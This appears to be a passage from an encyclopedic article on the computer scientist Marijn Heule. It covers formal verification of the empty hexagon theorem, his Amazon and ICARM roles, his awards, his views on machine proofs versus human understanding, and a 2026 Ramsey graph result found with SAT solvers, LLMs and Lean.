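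The methods also sped up the proof of an older result, that any 17 points contain a convex hexagon, empty or not. The proof took 1,500 processor hours in 2006 and takes less than nine seconds with Heule and Scheucher's approach.

### Verification in Lean

A verified checker had confirmed that the formula has no solution, but it was less certain that the formula correctly represented the geometry. Heule and Scheucher had no machine-checked proof that their first encoding was right, and they had tested the step from it to the longer one only for sets of up to 12 points. The encoding was also far too intricate to check by reading, unlike the triples program.

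*Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) closed most of this gap. All six authors, including Heule, were at Carnegie Mellon. They stated the theorem in Lean, using the definition of convexity from its standard library, and proved that any set of points without an empty hexagon would give a solution to the formula. They then had Lean write out the formula and solved all 312,418 subproblems again on a cluster in Pittsburgh. This run took 25,876.5 processor hours, longer than the original because the hardware was different. The Lean work took about 300 hours over three months and produced about 4,700 lines.

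They found one small error in the step of the original argument that rearranges the points to run both from left to right and anticlockwise around the first point. The step relied on x/y increasing in anticlockwise order, but the quantity that increases is the slope, y/x. They repaired the argument, and the theorem was unaffected.

A small change to the formula also gave them a verified proof of the 17-point result. The author who made the change did not understand that part of the proof and relied on Lean to catch any mistakes.

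The Lean proof takes as an axiom that the formula has no solution, because a separate program checked that part. No formal proof confirms that both programs worked on the same formula, so readers have to trust that they did. Subercaseaux and colleagues also note that Cruz-Filipe and others had already used a different proof assistant, Coq, to write a formal proof for the encoding of the Pythagorean triples problem.

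### Amazon

Heule and Scheucher ran the original hexagon computation on 1,000 of Amazon's cloud machines. Heule is an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works part-time for the company while keeping a university post. He belongs to the Automated Reasoning group of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business, which uses solvers for tasks such as software security and checking hardware designs. According to Amazon Science, many applications inside the company could use SAT solvers, and Heule can help by writing good encodings. He would prefer the encoding to be automated so that it no longer depends on him.

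Amazon gives no start date for the role. Heule had it by March 2024, when he listed it as an affiliation on the hexagon paper, and probably by 2022. Amazon's blurb for a discussion marking the eighth Federated Logic Conference, held in summer 2022, refers to him as part of the company. It is unclear whether he still has the role. Neither his homepage, as of November 2025, nor Dutch Formal Methods Day's *Marijn Heule*, a speaker biography from the same year, mentions Amazon. The homepage is weak evidence, though, because it still describes the first edition of the Handbook.

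His work with Amazon's researchers mainly aims to make proofs practical for solvers that run on many machines. In cube-and-conquer, the subproblems and their proofs are separate, but other distributed solvers run many CDCL programs on the same formula and let them exchange learned clauses. One program's clause may then depend on clauses from several other machines, so no machine has a complete proof. In 2023, Heule published *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Distributed SAT Solvers* with Dawn Michaelson, Dominik Schreiber, Benjamin Kiesl-Reiter and Mike Whalen, which presents a method for combining the partial proofs into one that an ordinary checker can read. A longer journal version followed in 2025.

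For the hexagon problem, Heule and his Amazon colleagues built a system that checks the proof while the solver runs. Previously, a verified checker could start only after DRAT-trim had added hints to the finished proof. The solver CaDiCaL can now write the hints itself and pass each step directly to a checker on a second processor core, so the proof doesn't need to be stored.

Heule told Amazon Science that checking can take 100 to 200 per cent of the solving time, and the article puts the new figure at around 10 per cent, which is the company's own number. Heule and Scheucher give no percentage, but they report that the checker easily kept up and finished as soon as the solver did. Amazon's figure probably refers to waiting time, because the checker occupies a second core throughout. Because the proof is not stored, anyone who wants to check it again has to repeat the whole computation,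 as the Lean team did.

Amazon's article, which is less careful about the history, attributes the question about empty polygons to Klein, whereas the paper attributes it to Erdős. The article also quotes Robert Jones, who calls Heule the best in the world at mapping complex problems to solvers. Jones is not a neutral judge, since he is Heule's colleague in the Automated Reasoning group, but the hexagon encoding is good evidence of that skill.

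### ICARM

Since 2025 Heule has also helped to lead the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM), a national mathematics institute at Carnegie Mellon. The university announced it that August in *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI*. The US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation fund the three-year pilot, which Avigad directs. The National Science Foundation's award record, *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics*, lists an estimated total of $6.6 million.

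The institute helps mathematicians use proof assistants such as Lean, automated reasoning, and machine learning. It offers technical support and training, and plans summer schools, workshops and a conference. Johndrow names Avigad, Heule and Welleck among its leaders. Each specialises in one of these areas, Heule in automated reasoning. Neither university article gives him a specific title at the institute.

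ICARM stands for the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics. This name appears in the award record, the 2025 announcement, a job advertisement by Avigad (2026), *ICARM Postdoctoral Fellowship*, and, as of May 2026, ICARM's *Resources* page. Johndrow expands the acronym as "Institute for Computation and AI for Research in Mathematics", which is probably a mistake.

### Best-paper awards

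Heule's homepage marks the papers that won or were nominated for best-paper awards. His 2018 CV confirms all but one of the awards up to that year.

| Year | Awards | Nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | BNAIC: identifying automata with a SAT solver | none |
| 2011 | HVC: *Cube and Conquer* | none |
| 2012 | HVC: *Automated Reencoding of Boolean Formulas* (homepage only) | none |
| 2016 | SAT: Pythagorean triples | none |
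| 2017 | TACAS: detecting denial-of-service vulnerabilities; CADE: *Short Proofs Without New Variables*; HVC: *PRuning Through Satisfaction* | none |
| 2018 | IJCAR: *Extended Resolution Simulates DRAT* | none |
| 2019 | none | TACAS: satisfaction-driven clause learning |
| 2020 | IJCAR: Keller's conjecture; SAT, student paper: *Mycielski Graphs and PR Proofs* | none |
| 2021 | none | TACAS: extended resolution proofs |
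| 2022 | none | SAT: *Migrating Solver State*; IJCAR, student paper: propagation redundant clauses |
| 2023 | LPAR: radio colourings of hypercubes | TACAS: the infinite grid; TACAS: proofs from distributed solvers |
| 2025 | CICM: symmetric constructions in geometry | none |

That makes twelve awards and six nominations, all at conferences on artificial intelligence, logic or verification. Kiesl-Reiter, who published as Benjamin Kiesl until 2022, co-authored three of the winning papers and three of the nominated ones.

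The biography from Dutch Formal Methods Day also lists the IJCAI-JAIR prize, which goes to a recent paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, but doesn't name the paper or the year. The prize was almost certainly for *Clause Elimination for SAT and QSAT* (2015), which Heule wrote with Matti Järvisalo, Florian Lonsing, Martina Seidl and Armin Biere. It is the only paper from before 2025 in that journal that his homepage lists.

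## His views on machine proofs and language models

Heule set out his views most fully in a November 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine. He had long asked whether computers should reason the way people do or in a completely different way, and he had concluded that they should reason differently. He credits all his successes to that insight. More contentiously, he also said that mathematicians "overvalue understanding and undervalue trust".

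### Brute reasoning

*The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) illustrates what he means by a different way with a small example. It uses a variant of Schur's problem with two colours, in which two different numbers and their sum may not all be the same colour. There are 512 ways to colour the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue, and none satisfies this rule. A solver can prove this with only six cases by branching on the colour of 1, then of 3, and of 5 where necessary.

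In one of them, 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. That makes 6 blue, because 2 + 4 = 6. Then 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red. This one chain of steps rules out 128 colourings.

Anyone can follow a chain of reasoning like this, but the solver produces it without a guiding idea, and a hard problem involves billions of such chains. Heule and Kullmann call this reasoning blind and uninformed, and consider that a strength.

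They were also answering a 2016 article in *Nature*, which had compared the triples proof unfavourably with a solution based on theory and described the computer as "ticking off possibilities". In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, the slides for a talk in Linz, Heule (2016) replied that a program that only ticked off possibilities might take forever. The slides use the word "alien" for a true statement, preferably a short one, that has only very long proofs. Heule thought that the statement that the limit is exactly 7825 was probably alien, though the weaker statement that some limit exists might still have a short proof. He accepted that the number 7825 has no meaning, but pointed out that the bugs in a complicated chip design have no meaning either, and engineers still need to know whether there are any.

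### Where the emphasis on trust comes from

In *Brute trust*, Heule (2018) recounts that his concern with trust began with a bug. While in Linz, he and Armin Biere worried about a technique in Biere's best solver that could remove solutions from a formula but was supposed to leave at least one. Biere had tested it on a million small problems without finding an error and considered it "experimentally correct". After studying the code for a few weeks, Heule wrote a formula by hand that had a solution, but that the program would report as having none. The mistake was in the idea behind the technique, and Heule's work on DRAT followed its discovery.

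In 2025 he extended the argument to mathematics as a whole, telling Quanta Magazine that no living mathematician understands all of it. Reputable people check each small piece, and others build on it because they trust the check. A machine can do that checking too, and Heule considers a machine-checked proof more trustworthy than most proofs on paper.

### The case for understanding

The best-known criticism of Heule's work is that the triples proof was "the most disgusting proof ever". Heule himself reported the remark, which gives no reasons, to Quanta Magazine nine years after the proof. He attributed it to Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, but did not say where Gowers had made it. *Brute trust* mentions that Heule met Gowers after the proof appeared, so it may have been in conversation.

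In September 2026, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They were criticising AI companies and did not mention SAT solvers, but their central claim is the opposite of Heule's. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Peter Scholze, another of the 25, had told Leiden University (2026) much the same in June.

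The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they worry that if companies mass-produce the answers, much of what normally surrounds a solution may never happen. Solving a famous problem has usually required new ideas, so it shows how far understanding has advanced. Other mathematicians then discuss the solution, simplify it and connect it with earlier work, until it is clear enough for a textbook. Students develop their skills on problems that their teachers choose for that purpose. Better proof checking would not satisfy the medallists, because they do not complain that the answers are wrong.

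The triples problem illustrates what a proof without ideas fails to provide. Heule and Kullmann conjecture that the answer is the same for any finite number of parts, but their proof for two parts does not extend to three. They found that the numbers up to ten million can be divided into three parts with no triple in any of them. A computation like the one for 7825 would have to go further, and they concede that nobody may ever know the answer. Schur's theorem, the corresponding result about sums, has a proof that people can read and that covers every number of parts at once.

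Heule's interview came ten months before the declaration, so he was answering the older complaint about unreadable proofs. Some of his work aids understanding more than the interview suggests. In April 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that at least five colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. His proof used an arrangement of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four colours. Heule used proof-checking tools to find one with 553 points. In *Brute trust* he called this a step towards understanding why five colours are necessary, and speculated that such tools might eventually produce the most elegant argument.

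In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. He wrote that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group, in which he seems to include himself, that their temperament was wrong.

He also reported that his research group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and that LLMs now prove them without any of the group's insights. This only partly supports Heule's view that machines need not imitate human reasoning, because LLMs learn from proofs that people wrote.

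Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, offered a defence closer to Heule's in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argued that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. The comparison works less well for Heule's largest proofs, because different specialists understand different parts of the classification, while nobody understands any substantial part of a 200-terabyte list of clauses.

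Heule values a theorem because others can safely build on it, while the medallists value it mainly for the ideas people gain in proving it. But Heule's work depends on those ideas too. He told Quanta Magazine that he had always solved open problems with mathematicians who had thought about them for years, and that he would have got nowhere alone. Schur number five is a partial exception, since he was its only author, although Victor Marek had been urging him to try it since 2008. If AI discourages people from spending years on hard problems, as the medallists fear, Heule's approach will also suffer.

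### A division of labour

Heule wants to combine LLMs with SAT solvers and Lean so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. His proposal in the interview works roughly like this:

1. An LLM takes the whole statement and suggests how to break it into smaller ones, called lemmas.
2. A SAT solver either proves each lemma or finds a counterexample. It also checks that the pieces cover every case.
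3. The LLM uses any counterexample to suggest a better lemma. Small counterexamples are the most useful, because they often make it obvious why the lemma fails.
4. Lean checks all the proofs and confirms that the lemmas add up to the original statement.

This resembles cube-and-conquer with an LLM in place of the look-ahead solver. Unlike a look-ahead solver, an LLM can miss a case, so the check in the second step is essential.

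Heule also thinks LLMs could learn to write encodings from good examples. He acknowledged that it would be hard to know whether such an encoding was correct, as the Lean work on the empty hexagon had shown. He did not discuss lemmas about infinitely many objects, which are common in mathematics and which a SAT solver can usually test only in small cases.

He said that removing people "would be a mistake" because they are still uniquely good at creative intuition and at finding new ways to look at a problem. In 2026 he made a similar case for combining methods, telling Johndrow that "each method has its blind spots". He said that proof assistants guided by people work best when a proof needs insight and structure, while automated solvers work best for checking millions of cases without a mistake.

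### The Ramsey graph paper

In April 2026, Heule and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), in which they used all three kinds of tool to answer a question from 1982.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. For given numbers s and t, a graph is "good" if it has no set of s vertices that are all joined to each other and no set of t vertices with no edges between them. A good graph is doubly saturated if adding any missing edge or removing any existing one would make it no longer good. The definition excludes graphs with every possible edge or none.

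The simplest example is a pentagon, with s and t both equal to three. It contains no triangle, and any three of its vertices include two neighbours. Adding a diagonal creates a triangle. Removing a side leaves a chain of five vertices, in which no two of the first, third and fifth are neighbours.

In 1980 Albertson and Berman asked whether there were others. Grinstead and Roberts found three and asked in 1982 whether there were more. Przybocki and colleagues proved that there are infinitely many. For s = 4, there is one with 6t − 11 vertices for every t ≥ 4.

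For t = 4, a complete list of the good graphs already existed. Six of them are doubly saturated, the smallest with 13 vertices. For t = 5 there are roughly 3 × 10^19 good graphs, far too many to list, so the team wrote a SAT encoding. They used a solver to show that no doubly saturated graph has 18 vertices or fewer. For 19 vertices, the solver ran for a day on one processor core without finishing.

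The team then guessed that the graph would be circulant, like the one with 13 vertices. In a circulant graph, the vertices are evenly spaced around a circle, and whether two share an edge depends only on how many steps apart they are. With 19 vertices there are nine possible distances, so there are only 512 combinations. One of them worked, with edges between vertices 4, 5, 6 or 8 steps apart. A more powerful parallel solver, Mallob, later found the same graph without the guess.

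For larger t the formulas became unwieldy, because excluding every set of t vertices without edges takes too many clauses. The team then used ChatGPT-5.1 Pro, which wrote its own search code and found a circulant graph for every t from 6 to 12.

That made nine examples, and ChatGPT quickly found that all of them had 6t − 11 vertices. The distances were harder to explain, because different sets of distances can describe the same graph. After rewriting them in a standard form, ChatGPT found a rule that fitted all nine. The distances are 1 and every number up to half the number of vertices that leaves a remainder of 3 or 4 when divided by 6. For 19 vertices, this gives 1, 3, 4 and 9. Multiplying each by 8 and counting the shorter way around the circle gives 8, 5, 6 and 4, the distances the team had already found.

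ChatGPT-5.1 Pro could not prove that the rule always works. A later model, ChatGPT-5.4 Pro, proved it and found a simpler description of the graphs, in which the distances for t = 5 are 3, 7, 8 and 9. One part of the proof shows that no four vertices all have edges between them. If four did, the gaps between them around the circle would add up to 19, and each gap would be either 3 or at least 7. Two gaps of 7 or more would bring the total to at least 20, so at least three of the gaps would be 3. Two of those would be next to each other, which would put two of the vertices 6 steps apart, but no edge has that length. The same reasoning works for every t.

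LLM proofs often contain subtle errors, so the team also wanted a proof in Lean. They asked Gemini 3 Deep Think to write out the argument in great detail and gave the result to Aristotle, Harmonic's program for translating written proofs into Lean. Aristotle produced a complete proof of more than 1,000 lines on its second attempt.

People chose the problem, designed the encoding and guessed that the graphs were circulant. They steered ChatGPT away from approaches they thought unpromising and towards the arithmetic of the distances. They gave almost no guidance on the proof itself, but they edited the written version, which had some unnecessary cases.

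The result shows that the three tools can work well together, but their roles differed from those Heule had proposed. The SAT solver supplied early data, including at most one of the nine examples, and showed that the example for t = 5 is the smallest possible, but it did not prove or refute any lemmas for the LLM. The LLMs did most of the remaining work.

The problem also suited the method. Przybocki and colleagues note that small cases were informative but hard to compute by hand, that many known techniques might have applied, and that the proof was likely to be elementary. A single success on such a problem doesn't show how often the method would work. On a related family with s = 3, the same approach produced a pattern that the team checked up to t = 63 but could not prove.

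The paper also addresses the complaint that "mere computations" cannot provide the understanding needed for a general proof. Przybocki and colleagues reply that SAT solving should be the start of the discovery process, not its end. This position is more modest than the one Heule took in the interview, and the medallists could probably accept it. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Trefor Bazett cited the paper in arguing that AI could help bring about a golden age of mathematics. Przybocki and colleagues took that phrase from Gowers, who predicted such an age in 2000.

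### Problems that people had not solved

Heule told Quanta Magazine that he wanted "to see AI solve the first problem that humans cannot". LLMs had done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people can solve those problems too. He added that SAT solvers had already settled several questions that have no human proof.

The Ramsey result partly meets his wish. The question had been open since 1982, an LLM found the proof, and Lean confirmed it. But hardly anyone had worked on the question in those years, so the fact that it stayed open is poor evidence that people could not have solved it.

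The unit distance problem is a much better test. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a row gives n − 1 pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could improve on this by a fixed power of n. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε greater than zero and for arbitrarily large n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. Alon, Bloom, Gowers and other mathematicians published a simplified and somewhat more general version of the model's proof. Experts had thus begun to digest and improve the solution, which the medallists consider essential work.

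According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers wrote in August 2026 that disproving a conjecture by counterexample requires finding one object, whereas a proof has to cover every case. He added that models can also prove hard things. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that a few weeks later AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, and that the medallists' declaration followed within a week.

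The unit distance result fulfilled Heule's wish in less than a year, if he meant problems that people had tried and failed to solve. The problem is not beyond people altogether, because mathematicians can follow the proof and might have found it themselves. The Pythagorean triples problem is still a better candidate if he meant problems of that kind. SAT solvers alone cannot prove the unit distance result, because it concerns infinitely many sets of points and no single formula could express it.
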